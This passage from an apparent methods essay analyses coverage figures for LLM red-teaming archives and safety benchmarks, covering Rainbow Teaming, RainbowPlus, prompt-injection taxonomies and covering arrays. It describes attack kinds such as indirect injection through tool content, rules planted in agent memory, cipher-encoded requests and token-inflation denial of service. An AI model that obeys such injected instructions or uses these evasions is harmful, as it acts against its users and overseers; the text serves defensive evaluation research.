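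On 100 pairs of prompts and responses from the safety archives, two people agreed with each other 83% of the time and with GPT-4 81% of the time. Samvelyan and colleagues reasonably concluded that GPT-4 could stand in for a human judge on these archives. But at that level of human agreement, some cells would change status if another person judged them.

Broad categories also make the grid easier to fill. Samvelyan and colleagues replaced the ten risk categories with 100 specific harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and generated 1,000 prompts in the same ten styles. They sampled four responses to each prompt and counted the prompt as successful if any response was harmful. According to Llama Guard, 66 prompts succeeded, covering 41 of the 100 behaviours. According to JailbreakBench's own classifier, only 8 succeeded, covering 7 behaviours. A search that can fill more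 than 90% of the cells in a grid of broad categories may therefore miss most of the specific harms within those categories.

An archive is also specific to the model it was built against. Samvelyan and colleagues ran their Mistral 7B archives on other models, again allowing four responses per prompt. The prompts succeeded 96% of the time on Mistral itself, 65% on Vicuna, 12% on GPT-4o and 1% on Llama 2-chat 7B. An evaluator who reused the Mistral archive to test Llama 2 would have a full grid and almost no failures, even though a search aimed at Llama 2 found successful prompts for more than 90% of the same cells.

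### The retraining test

Developers can find out how much of each cell the archived prompts represent by training a model on them. Samvelyan and colleagues generated 15 archives, containing 1,500 prompts in total, against Llama 2-chat 7B. They set aside three archives (300 prompts) for testing and used the other twelve for training, so each cell of the grid had twelve training prompts. Llama 2-chat 70B wrote a safe refusal to each training prompt, and they trained the 7B model on these pairs.

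| Test of Llama 2-chat 7B | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 300 held-out archive prompts, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| The same prompts, judged by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| A fresh search over the same grid | 92% | 39% |

After the retraining, about one in 300 held-out prompts still worked, as judged by GPT-4. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by less than one percentage point. PAIR, a rival attack method, succeeded 14% of the time on the JailbreakBench behaviours before the retraining and never succeeded afterwards.

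Samvelyan and colleagues then reran the whole search on the retrained model, over the same 100 cells. After 2,000 iterations, the search had found successful prompts for 39% of the cells.

The 0.3% is the share of prepared prompts that succeed, and the 39% is the share of cells in which a persistent attacker eventually finds a prompt that works, so some gap between them is normal. But if the 300 prompts had been a random sample from everything the cells represent, one success would put the failure rate below about 1.6% with 95% confidence, and a reader would take that as a sign that the cells were safe.

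The held-out prompts were a poor sample for that purpose. They came from the same program as the training prompts, with the same mutator and instructions, and had been tuned to the old version of the model. The fresh search could look for whatever the retraining had missed. Twelve prompts per cell had evidently not covered those cells fully, and one per cell would cover them even less well.

Samvelyan and colleagues expected further rounds of searching and retraining to make the model more robust still. Their result also shows how to test a claim about an archive's coverage. If a new search over an already full grid keeps finding attacks, the old prompts did not represent their cells. For the retrained model, coverage stayed at 100% under the one-prompt rule but fell from 92% to 39% under the success rule.

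### Archives that keep more prompts

Two later methods respond to the limit of one prompt per cell. Ruby Teaming (Han, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) adds a memory. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a cache that serves as a third dimension of the archive and keeps track of more successful attacks, so the search loses fewer useful intermediate prompts. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, set out below, Ruby Teaming reaches more cells than Rainbow Teaming but still leaves many empty.

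RainbowPlus, by Dang and colleagues, removes the limit on how many prompts a cell can hold. In each of 1,000 iterations, the mutator writes 20 candidates. A small classifier, Llama-Guard-3-1B, estimates the probability that the response to each candidate is unsafe, and the method adds every candidate with a probability above 0.6 to the target cell without replacing any already there.

Dang and colleagues report that RainbowPlus generated 100 times as many unique prompts as Rainbow Teaming, 10,418 against 100 on Ministral-8B, with an attack success rate of 95.55% against 54.36%. Both halves of this comparison need care:

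- The 100 is the capacity of Rainbow Teaming's archive. It would be 100 however many working attacks the search had passed through and discarded.
- The 10,418 prompts and the 95.55% belong to different versions of RainbowPlus. The success rate comes from a version that keeps only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell, measured on one set of seed prompts. The version that keeps everything had success rates of 87% to 89% on the same model.

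The keep-all archive still holds many more working prompts. At an average success rate of 88%, about 9,200 of its 10,418 prompts worked, whereas Rainbow Teaming's rates on the same model correspond to about 59 working prompts out of 100. If the keep-all archive's prompts were spread evenly, each cell would hold about 104.

It is less clear whether those 104 prompts are 104 different tests. Dang and colleagues measured diversity as one minus self-BLEU and found 0.84 for both methods on Ministral. Because self-BLEU takes a lot of computation on large collections, they measured it only on the version with one prompt per cell. The score therefore shows that the best prompts from different cells vary as much as Rainbow Teaming's do, but it doesn't measure variety within a cell, where the extra prompts are. A prompt counts as unique if its text differs from the others at all, even by one word.

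Returning to a numerical score brings back the risk that Samvelyan and colleagues saw when they tested without the pairwise judge. It also makes Dang and colleagues' search faster, because scoring 20 candidates independently takes far fewer judge calls than comparing each with every prompt in the cell. For the final count they used Llama-Guard-3-8B, a larger classifier from the same family. Nearly all the stored prompts had passed the smaller classifier during the search, but the larger one accepted 70% to 76% of those for Llama-3.1-8B and 40% of those for Gemma-2-9B with one set of seeds. A judge from a different family might accept fewer.

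RainbowPlus still chooses the cell before it writes the prompt, so storing more prompts does not confirm that their labels are correct. It stores only prompts that score above the threshold, so evaluators cannot use the number of prompts in a cell to estimate how often the model fails there. If a cell holds 104 attacks, they might have come from 110 attempts or 10,000. The axes are also still chosen by hand, which Dang and colleagues list as a limitation of the method.

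### Archives that read the label afterwards

Wang and colleagues return to the order of MAP-Elites, which classifies a solution after running it. Their grid has 154 cells, one for each combination of Llama Guard 3's 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, which are Rainbow Teaming's ten plus the straightforward request. After the model answers a prompt, Llama Guard 3 assigns a risk category based on the prompt and response, and a second language model assigns a style based on the prompt. The prompt goes into the cell for those two labels, even if the attacker was aiming for another.

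The labels also shape the attackers. Wang and colleagues train four of them, each specialising in some of the styles, by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good outputs. The program asks an attacker for a particular category and style and pays a reward of

reward = probability of the requested category × probability of the requested style × probability that the response is unsafe

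If the judges give 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the reward is 0.36. If the attack works just as well but the style judge gives only a 0.1 probability that the prompt has the requested style, the reward drops to 0.07. An attacker that ignores its instructions gets little reward, whereas in Rainbow Teaming an off-style prompt can win the cell.

Wang and colleagues also used this grid to re-score earlier methods, with labels that judges assigned afterwards. The table shows coverage, with the QD-score (maximum 154) in brackets, for archives aimed at three models. GFlowNets, the strongest competing method, trains a single attacker to sample prompts in proportion to their reward and encourages variety in their wording and meaning.

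| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompts | 11% (6.6) | 12% (2.2) | 13% (3.1) |
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% (32.1) | 66% (53.2) | 46% (60.0) |
| Ruby Teaming | 58% (45.5) | 82% (74.8) | 54% (64.6) |
| GFlowNets | 74% (80.2) | 75% (77.0) | 80% (101.3) |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96% (102.2) | 98% (93.9) | 98% (130.2) |

Rainbow Teaming, which usually fills its own grid, covered between 40% and 66% here. The shortfall is an unreliable estimate of its labelling errors, because the run started from weak seed prompts and the judges also make mistakes. But it does show that coverage can differ greatly depending on whether the grid is filled using assigned or observed labels. Ruby Teaming did better, but its coverage on Qwen2.5-7B had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across runs, so a single run could have made it look excellent or poor.

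Coverage and QD-score sometimes rank methods differently. On Gemma-2-9B, Ruby Teaming covers more cells than GFlowNets (82% against 75%) but has a slightly lower QD-score, because its prompts are weaker on average. In this archive too, a filled cell may not mean that the prompt drew an unsafe response. The seed prompts fill about 18 cells for Gemma-2-9B with a combined QD-score of 2.2, an average of 0.12 per cell, so most of them probably drew safe responses.

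Wang and colleagues summarise their results as an improvement of 25.97% in QD-score and 27.63% in coverage. These are relative gains over GFlowNets, averaged over the three models. In percentage points, coverage rose by 22, 23 and 18. Dividing the QD-score by the number of filled cells shows where the gain came from:

| Average fitness per filled cell | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
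| GFlowNets | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The average prompt was about as strong under both methods, so almost all of the gain in QD-score comes from higher coverage, and the two headline percentages mostly reflect the same improvement.

The comparison also favours the new method because Wang and colleagues trained their attackers to fill this particular grid, while GFlowNets was not trained on it. Their attackers reached 75% to 83% coverage at an early stage of training, before any reinforcement learning, just from being asked for a category and a style. The result is good evidence that attackers can learn to hit named cells, but weaker evidence that they find more of a model's weaknesses, which need not follow the same 154 divisions.

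The labels now come from a judge, so the figures depend on its accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested this by relabelling the styles with another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, while keeping the prompts and their unsafe-probabilities fixed. The QD-score of their method fell from 102.2 to 96.2 on Llama-3.1-8B, from 93.9 to 91.9 on Gemma-2-9B and from 130.2 to 117.4 on Qwen2.5-7B. The competing methods' scores also fell, and the ranking did not change. The test did not check the other axis, risk category. Llama Guard 3 still supplied both that label and the unsafe-probability, as it had during training, so the attackers could have learned to exploit its errors without this test revealing it.

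Observed labels partly solve the problem of near-duplicates. Each prompt gets one style, so a text that mixes slang and role-play can no longer count for both. But two almost identical prompts still fill two cells if a small edit changes the style the judge assigns. Preventing that requires a measure of similarity between prompts that does not use the categories. Wang and colleagues deliberately moved away from such measures because prompts with different wording may be the same kind of attack.

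The 2026 paper *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* describes a MAP-Elites search that evolves and archives readable attack strategies instead of token strings. The archive's axes are the type of strategy and the method of encoding the request. The highest fitness was 0.8 against both GPT-4o-mini, with hypothetical and multi-turn framings, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with direct requests in a simple letter-substitution cipher. No strategy scored above 0.4 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

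Readable strategies let a developer see what an attack does and look for others like it, which is hard when a method's output is gibberish. They also make it easier for a person to spot a wrong label. But the best score per model measures only the strongest attack, not how many cells held a working one. The two axes, strategy and encoding, also don't record the kind of harm, so every request in a full archive could be about fraud.

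## How the choice of axes sets the figure

Fixed test suites can miss the same differences as an archive whose axes leave out the kind of harm. The audit by Iyer and colleagues, which put three public suites at 25% coverage, is a good test of the second premise, that the axes capture the differences that matter. They published the whole grid, so anyone can recount the same suites with different axes.

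### From 932 papers to 24 cells

Iyer and colleagues asked whether public test suites together cover the attacks that researchers have described. They took 932 papers, dated from 2023 to the first half of 2026, from the Promptfoo LLM Security Database. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to list the named attacks in each paper that work on a model already in use, leaving out attacks on the training process. This produced 6,366 mentions, many of which were the same attack under different names. One method that searches for effective strings of characters had 29 names across 376 papers. Merging duplicates left 2,521 attacks.

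They sorted these attacks into a tree of attack types with 507 leaves, which are the most specific types. Attacks from the papers fall under 401 of the leaves. They added the other 106 for attacks that the wider security literature describes or that seemed possible in principle. A language model assigned most attacks to their leaves, and expert reviewers judged 92% of a sample of 200 assignments correct.

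Finally, the team placed each leaf in one cell of a grid of four targets by six techniques. The targets come from STRIDE, a standard list of six kinds of security threat. They are bypassing safety training to obtain harmful text, hijacking a system or its tools, stealing information, and disrupting a service. The techniques differ in the defence that they get round:

- Instructional attacks get round the model's ranking of whose instructions come first.
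- Persuasion gets round safety training that does not hold up against social manipulation.
- Obfuscation gets round filters that inspect the input.
- Cross-modal attacks use images or audio to get round safety measures built for text.
- Indirect injection gets round the boundary between the user's instructions and outside data.
- Attacks on model internals interfere with the model's own computation.

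The table gives the number of leaves in each cell. The letters mark the cells that HarmBench (H), InjecAgent (I) and AgentDojo (A) cover, with an asterisk for partial coverage.

| | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | 78 H* | 108 H | 125 H | 53 H* | 0 | 13 |
| System hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 I, A | 0 |
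| Information theft | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 I, A | 13 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The 25% figure depends on the choice of axes, which came from STRIDE and the team's own judgement. The 932 papers supplied most of the leaves but not the axes, so they support the figure less than their number suggests. The team dropped two of STRIDE's six threats, spoofing and repudiation, because they thought neither applied to attacks on a model in use. If they had kept both as rows that no suite tests, coverage would have been 6 of 36 cells, or 17%.

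### What the three suites fill

HarmBench combines 510 harmful behaviours with 18 attack methods, all aimed at safety training, so its four cells are in the top row. Its two partial cells hold two or three methods each, below the audit's threshold of five for full coverage. The persuasion cell has exactly five, but two are variants of one method. Counting them as one would make this cell partial too and reduce the strict count from 4 cells to 3.

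InjecAgent and AgentDojo test agents that read hostile instructions in the content their tools return. InjecAgent pairs each of 17 user tasks with 30 harmful actions and 32 data thefts, which gives 510 + 544 = 1,054 tests. AgentDojo has 629 tests in four simulated environments. Both fill the indirect-injection cells for system hijacking and information theft. Iyer and colleagues also mapped AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, which added no new cells.

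Of the 18 empty cells, nine are in the service-disruption row or the model-internals column, which no suite covers. Iyer and colleagues cite real attacks there, including one that made models produce up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens (units of text) while still answering correctly, and another that cut a service to 1% of its capacity with five requests a minute. None of the six suites would detect either attack, because they check the content of the model's output, not the computing resources used to produce it.

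InjecAgent and AgentDojo fill the same two cells, so Iyer and colleagues are wrong to report in their audit that the three suites have no cells in common and that no suite cross-checks another. Those claims hold only between HarmBench and the other two suites. An evaluator could drop either InjecAgent or AgentDojo and still report 25%, but dropping HarmBench would leave 2 of 24 cells, or 8%.

The other problem is in the cell for information theft by indirect injection, where InjecAgent has 544 tests but the taxonomy has no leaf. Iyer and colleagues attribute the zero to a gap in the literature, but InjecAgent and AgentDojo are published examples of such attacks. More likely, the zero arose because the team placed these two suites directly, by the attacker's goal and mechanism, whereas each leaf could go in only one cell. An injection that makes an agent send private data to a stranger is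 theft by its goal and hijacking by its method. If all the data thefts counted as hijacking, the suites would fill 5 of 24 cells, or 21%.

The cell for cross-modal service disruption is also empty, although the papers describe such an attack, which uses altered video to make a model's output more than 200 times longer. The team classified it in a neighbouring cell. A zero in the table may therefore mean only that the attacks were classified elsewhere.

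### Removing an axis

The same three suites give very different figures when evaluators count only one of the two axes:

| Cells counted | Including partial coverage | Excluding partial coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Target and technique together | 6 of 24 (25%) | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| Target only | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Technique only | 5 of 6 (83%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |

Removing the target axis raises the coverage figure without any new tests. HarmBench tests persuasion against safety training, but without separate targets, that test also counts as covering persuasion for theft, hijacking and disruption.

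Removing an axis from a complete grid can never lower coverage. Suppose the grid has *a* rows and *b* columns, and the suite has at least one filled cell in *r* of the rows. All the filled cells lie in those *r* rows, so there are at most *r* × *b* of them. Therefore

filled cells ÷ (*a* × *b*) ≤ (*r* × *b*) ÷ (*a* × *b*) = *r* ÷ *a*

The right-hand side is the coverage after the columns are removed. The two sides are equal only when the suite fills every cell in each row it touches. The result also holds if a cell needs a minimum number of prompts to count as covered, because a merged cell pools the prompts of its parts. Removing both axes leaves a single cell, which one test fills, for a coverage of 100%.

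The proof only works if every row has the same number of cells. Suppose five techniques are possible against one target and only one against another. A suite that tests all five against the first target and nothing against the second covers 5 of 6 cells, or 83%. Without the technique axis, it covers 1 of 2 targets, or 50%. If evaluators exclude more cells from some rows than from others, they cannot assume that fewer axes means a higher figure.

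On a complete grid, the same rule means that adding an axis can never raise coverage. A missing axis is hard to notice because the grid has no empty cells for what it leaves out. Language is the clearest example. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026, of which 165, or 85%, are in English only. This gap is not visible in Iyer and colleagues' grid, which treats translation into a low-resource language as a form of obfuscation. HarmBench fills the obfuscation cell with methods that search for unusual strings of characters, so the cell counts as fully covered without a single translated prompt. If evaluators added ten languages as a third axis and the three suites contained only English tests, coverage would fall to 6 of 240 cells, or 2.5%.

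Treating language as obfuscation also assumes that people change language to hide something. Someone who writes in Zulu because it is their first language isn't hiding anything, but the model's safety training may still work less well on their request. Solanke recommends checking suites for language concentration before using them to support claims about real deployments, a check that needs information from outside the grid.

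A grid with one axis can look almost complete. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) sorts benchmarks by the risk they test, and most of its risk categories now have at least one main benchmark. Seven address attacks on an agent's memory and stored state, but none tests whether an agent loses its safety instructions when it condenses a long conversation to save space. Most benchmarks in the review run each scenario once in a sandbox, with very little repetition under changed conditions. Adding an axis for how each benchmark tests its risk would therefore reveal many empty cells in the grid. The review and the 25% audit cover different suites, so the choice of axes doesn't explain the whole difference in coverage.

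### Which cells belong in the denominator

Evaluators also have to decide which combinations to count. Iyer and colleagues keep all 24 because they consider every pairing of target and technique coherent. Of the five cells without leaves, they class two as compound, meaning that an attacker would have to get past two defences at once. For example, an attacker who uses indirect injection to obtain harmful text needs the injected instruction to cross the trust boundary and also overcome safety training. A single technique could achieve each of the other three combinations, but no leaf represents them.

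Excluding some of these cells would change the figure as follows:

| Cells left out of the count | Filled ÷ counted | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 ÷ 24 | 25% |
| The two compound cells | 6 ÷ 22 | 27% |
| All five cells without a leaf | 5 ÷ 19 | 26% |
| The four of those five that no suite fills | 6 ÷ 20 | 30% |
| The model-internals column | 6 ÷ 20 | 30% |
| The model-internals column and the service-disruption row | 6 ÷ 15 | 40% |

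Excluding an empty cell raises coverage, and excluding a filled one lowers it unless coverage is already 100%. The third line of the table shows the result of excluding both kinds, where the effects nearly cancel. Evaluators who choose exclusions after seeing which cells are empty can therefore raise coverage, even if each exclusion sounds reasonable.

The last two lines are reasonable because model-internals attacks mostly need access that a suite of prompts cannot provide, and service disruption needs measurements of time and cost. But these are limits of current suites, and attackers can still use both kinds of attack. Excluding them would remove the audit's most useful finding. The compound cells should stay too. They are harder to attack, but Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have demonstrated attacks that combine injection with persuasion or obfuscation. The case for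 keeping unstudied cells is strongest, since the audit is meant to find them.

Which combinations are impossible depends on the system under test. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injections by nine properties with two possible values each, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. An injection cannot plant a lasting rule in an assistant that retains nothing between sessions, so for that assistant the number halves to 256. If the user can also see everything the assistant reads, no injection can be hidden, and 128 remain. An evaluator testing that assistant should leave out the other 384, but one describing a suite for use on any system should include them.

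Chang and colleagues rule out a value only when they know that the system cannot support it, and record the label as unknown when the information is missing. AgentDojo, for instance, does not specify whether its injected text comes from a source that the system trusts. Counting such a cell as filled would claim coverage without evidence, while excluding it would treat missing documentation as proof that the attack is impossible. The clearest report gives the full count, the reduced count and the reason for each exclusion.

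### When a property deserves an axis

If more axes can only lower coverage on a complete grid, evaluators need a way to decide when to stop adding them. Chang and colleagues admit a property only if it captures a distinction that the other properties cannot fully express and changing its value makes a material difference to defence. The change might affect whether an existing defence works at all, what it has to observe, where it has to intervene, or what it assumes about the system.

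Nine properties passed. The table summarises why each one matters to defenders.

| Property | Its two values | Why defenders need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Untrusted or trusted | Limits on untrusted sources do not stop an attack from a trusted one |
| Fragmentation | One piece of text or several | A filter that checks each input separately can miss the combination |
| Visibility | Visible or hidden | A person reviewing the page may never see the instruction |
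| Interpretability | Readable or in need of decoding | The agent may understand text that the reviewer or filter does not |
| Conditionality | Unconditional or conditional | A trial run may not meet the condition that triggers the attack |
| Agent state | Unchanged or changed for later tasks | Deleting the original text does not delete a stored rule |
| Topic | Unrelated or related to the user's task | An attack on the task itself is hard to tell from normal content |
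| Effect | Changes actions or only their content | An expected payment can still go to the wrong account |
| User's task | Disrupted or preserved | A correct answer does not rule out a harmful side effect |

Chang and colleagues illustrate the second criterion with an assistant that reads outside documents and has a long-term memory. One type of defence tracks where information came from and stops untrusted text from triggering sensitive actions. It can block an injected instruction to act immediately, but if the instruction makes the assistant save a rule in memory, the rule may return in a later session as trusted guidance, and the defence no longer recognises it. Defenders then also need controls on what the assistant writes to memory and how it reuses it. If a suite has no axis for memory, a defence could pass every test without facing the kind of attack it doesn't address.

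The distinctness criterion excludes axes that mostly repeat another axis, since these add impossible cells and little information. Suppose evaluators added "formal or informal" as a third axis to the invented grid of three styles and four risk categories. Slang is always informal, so 4 of the 24 cells would be impossible to fill, and the highest possible score would be about 83%.

Both criteria apply beyond prompt injection. Language easily meets them, because a refusal that works in English may fail in another language, and axes for risk category and attack style don't capture that difference. Prompt length, an axis in one of the Rainbow Teaming grids, needs more evidence. It would be worth including if defences that stop short attacks often failed on longer versions of the same attacks. Otherwise, it adds cells that a search can fill by padding its prompts.

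The second criterion's weakness is that it depends on the defences people already know about. A property that makes no difference today might matter for a new kind of filter. Applying the criterion properly also takes experiments, and Chang and colleagues argue for most of their properties by reasoning about how defences work. In their experiment, a model that had resisted 40 injections failed to resist some of the variants rewritten to change three properties. This result supports those three as a group.

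### Classifying more than the attack text

Most grids sort tests by the text of the attack. Chang and colleagues argue that the classification should also include the user's task and the system. Suppose a document contains a line asking the reader to send the finished report to a certain address. That line is an injection if the user asked the agent for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions. A request for confidential financial details can likewise be ordinary from a colleague and an attack from an outsider.

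Three of their nine properties (fragmentation, interpretability and conditionality) depend mainly on the attack text. Three others depend on how the attack relates to the user's task, and the remaining three on what the system trusts, shows and stores. A grid built only from the three text properties would have 2³ = 8 cells, each standing for 64 of the 512 combinations of all nine. A suite of eight tests could cover 100% of that grid but only 1.6% of the full set.

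With this approach, coverage also may not transfer between systems. The same email can be untrusted in one company's assistant and trusted in another's, so moving a suite between them can change which cells it fills even if every word stays the same. Labelling also becomes harder, because the labeller has to judge what the user authorised. Chang and colleagues treat booking a hotel and booking a flight as different topics, but note that a developer might reasonably divide topics differently.

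### PIAtlas and the opposite choice

PIAtlas, the taxonomy of prompt injection in *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), sorts attacks along a single axis, how the attacker builds the text. It leaves out how the text reaches the model, what the attacker wants and how the attacker found the wording. It defines one class of attack for each of six decisions that a model makes before it acts on a piece of text. An attacker can manipulate the instruction itself, fake its source, make it hard for filters to read, offer a reason to comply, change the situation in which the model judges the request, or dictate the form of the response.

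Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks. They count a class as covered if at least 5% of a benchmark's templates use it. The two agent suites from the audit come out as follows:

| | Target-by-technique grid | PIAtlas classes |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 2 of 24 (8%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| AgentDojo | 2 of 24 (8%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

AgentDojo and InjecAgent look identical on Iyer and colleagues' grid, but their templates differ greatly. In AgentDojo, 89% of templates give the model a reason to comply, such as by posing as the user, while none of InjecAgent's do. However, PIAtlas cannot show whether a suite tests data theft, because its axis does not include the attacker's goal. HarmBench has no PIAtlas score, since the taxonomy covers only attacks that override an application's or user's instructions.

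Under the 5% rule, adding templates to a suite can reduce the number of classes it covers. About 3 of AgentDojo's 36 templates cover obfuscation. If evaluators pooled all 36 with InjecAgent's 105, the share would fall to 2%, and the combined suite would cover three classes, one fewer than AgentDojo alone.

LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which people attacked an email assistant and adapted to its defences, provides evidence that the construction axis matters. Obfuscation appears in 69% of the competition templates that Damianakis and Psounis sampled, compared with 5% of the benchmark templates. Faked sources appear in 76%, compared with 35%. Attackers evidently chose different constructions when they faced a live defence. However, only about 2% of submissions succeeded, so the percentages measure what attackers tried and provide little evidence of what worked.

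PIAtlas also helps explain the compound cells in the audit. Damianakis and Psounis point out that Iyer and colleagues put delivery on the same axis as construction. Indirect injection describes how a text arrives, while persuasion and obfuscation describe how the attacker wrote it. A persuasive instruction hidden in a document belongs in both columns, so a grid that allows only one column per attack has to treat the combination as a special case. If delivery had its own axis, the combination would be an ordinary cell.

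The rules for changing PIAtlas resemble Chang and colleagues' criteria. A new class must work through a mechanism that no existing class covers, not fit as a technique within an existing class, appear in at least three independent public sources, and call for a different kind of defence. Two classes merge if models turn out to treat them as a single decision. Damianakis and Psounis checked their six classes against 1,488 categories from 44 earlier taxonomies and standards, and none required a seventh. Of those categories, 779 matched a PIAtlas class. The other 709 (48%) describe properties on other axes that PIAtlas leaves out, such as delivery and goal. The comparison therefore supports the six classes as a division of one axis.

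### How useful a partial grid can be

All three groups accept that their schemes are incomplete. Iyer and colleagues call their dimensions "design choices, not natural kinds". Damianakis and Psounis describe their classes as a heuristic approximation and treat their coverage as a hypothesis that new attacks could refute. Chang and colleagues name two properties they might add, the medium of the attack (text, image or audio) and its ability to spread between agents. They argue that any grid leaves something out but is still useful if its makers state what it covers. They ask benchmark authors to list which categories and combinations they test, which they deliberately exclude, and which they cannot determine.

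The work by Iyer and colleagues is a good defence of using a grid to find gaps. They took one empty cell, service disruption by instructional attacks, and worked out what a benchmark for it would need. The cell has 13 leaves, which they sorted into three groups, and 37 attacks from 25 papers. Published results showed that a test would have to record the number of tokens, the waiting time, the cost and whether the answer was still correct.

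Findings about gaps also depend less on the choice of axes than the percentage does. The audit's coverage ranges from 17% to 83% in the recounts above, but the service-disruption row stays empty however evaluators merge or divide the techniques. Adding a column or an axis can open gaps in a full grid, but it can't fill a row that contains no tests. Proprietary suites may test service disruption, and a labelling error could hide a test that belongs in that row.

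Stating the scope is a weaker defence of a high figure, because authors can list only the omissions they have thought of. Iyer and colleagues checked their tree against an independent survey. Of the 26 relevant papers the survey cited, 18 were missing from their collection, but the techniques in all 18 already had a place in the tree. This is reassuring about missing attacks but less useful for finding missing axes, since a new technique can fit into the tree even if nobody has tried it in another language. Comparing a grid with taxonomies that have different axes, as Damianakis and Psounis did, is more likely to reveal missing axes.

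People also tend to drop a percentage's scope when they repeat it. The audit's result could be reported with its scope as "The three suites test 6 of 24 combinations of attack target and technique, two of them partially. None tests service disruption or attacks on model internals, and the count does not separate tests by language." From the last clause, an evaluator testing a chatbot for Zulu speakers could tell that the figure does not show how well the suites cover Zulu.

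## Single categories, pairs and full combinations

Even with well-chosen axes, evaluators have to decide whether to count the categories on each axis, the pairs of categories from different axes, or the full combinations, which are the cells of the grid. Covering categories or pairs takes far fewer tests than covering cells. It can substitute for covering cells only if the third premise holds, so that a model that handles two categories separately also handles them together.

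### Three figures for one suite

Cody and colleagues define a general measure that includes all three counts. The evaluator picks a number *t*, lists every valid combination of *t* categories from *t* different axes, and counts how many appear in the suite:

*t*-way coverage = combinations of *t* categories that appear in at least one test ÷ all valid combinations of *t* categories

Coverage with *t* = 1 is single-category coverage, and with *t* = 2 it is pairwise coverage. When *t* equals the number of axes, it is cell coverage under the one-prompt rule. In a grid with two axes, such as the target-by-technique grid of Iyer and colleagues, a pair is a full combination. Pairwise and cell coverage therefore differ only in grids with three or more axes.

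Chang and colleagues describe prompt injections with nine two-valued properties, which give 18 categories and 512 full combinations. There are 36 ways to choose two of the nine properties, and each choice gives four pairs of values, for a total of 144 pairs. One test has one value for every property, so it covers 9 categories, 36 pairs and 1 full combination.

Suppose a suite has two tests. The first has the more common value on every axis (a single visible, readable, unconditional piece of text from an untrusted source, and so on), and the second has the rarer value on every axis. Together they cover all 18 categories but only 72 pairs, because neither test mixes a common value with a rare one.

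| Suite | Single categories (18) | Pairs (144) | Triples (672) | Full combinations (512) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 9 (50%) | 36 (25%) | 84 (13%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| Two opposite tests | 18 (100%) | 72 (50%) | 168 (25%) | 2 (0.4%) |
| Six well-chosen tests | 18 (100%) | 144 (100%) | 462 (69%) | 6 (1.2%) |

An evaluator could truthfully report that the two opposite tests cover 100% of single categories, 50% of pairs or 0.4% of full combinations. A reader who sees only "100% of categories" cannot tell that the suite has two prompts.

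High pairwise coverage can also hide a large gap. Each pair of categories appears in 2⁷ = 128 of the 512 cells. A suite that left out one pair but filled the other 384 cells would include every category and 143 of the 144 pairs, for a pairwise coverage of 99%. But a quarter of the grid would be empty, and the suite might contain no hidden injections split across several pieces of text.

### Covering arrays

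The six tests in the last row of the table form a covering array, a set of tests in which every combination of *t* categories appears at least once. In the version below, 1 stands for the rarer value of each property and 0 for the more common one.

| | Trusted source | Several pieces | Hidden | Needs decoding | Conditional | Changes agent's state | Related to user's task | Changes content only | Preserves user's task |
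|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Test 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Test 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Test 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Test 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of 0 and 1. Test 1 has a 1 in both. In tests 2 to 6, every column has exactly two 1s, and no two columns have them in the same two rows, so each column has a 1 in some row where the other has a 0. Together, the 1s of the two columns fill at most four of those five rows, so at least one row has a 0 in both.

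No suite of five tests could do the same. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the known result for axes with two values. *N* tests can cover all pairs of values for at most as many axes as there are ways to choose ⌈*N*/2⌉ items from *N* − 1, where ⌈*N*/2⌉ is half of *N*, rounded up.

| Number of tests | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
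| Most two-valued axes covered in pairs | 3 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 35 |

Five tests are enough for only four axes, so nine axes need six. Those six would also cover a tenth.

The reduction in tests is larger when the axes have more categories. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, describe a device with 20 inputs of ten values each, which allows 10²⁰ combinations. Covering all pairs takes at least 100 tests, and one tool did it with 180. They estimate that covering all combinations of four inputs would take about 20,000 tests.

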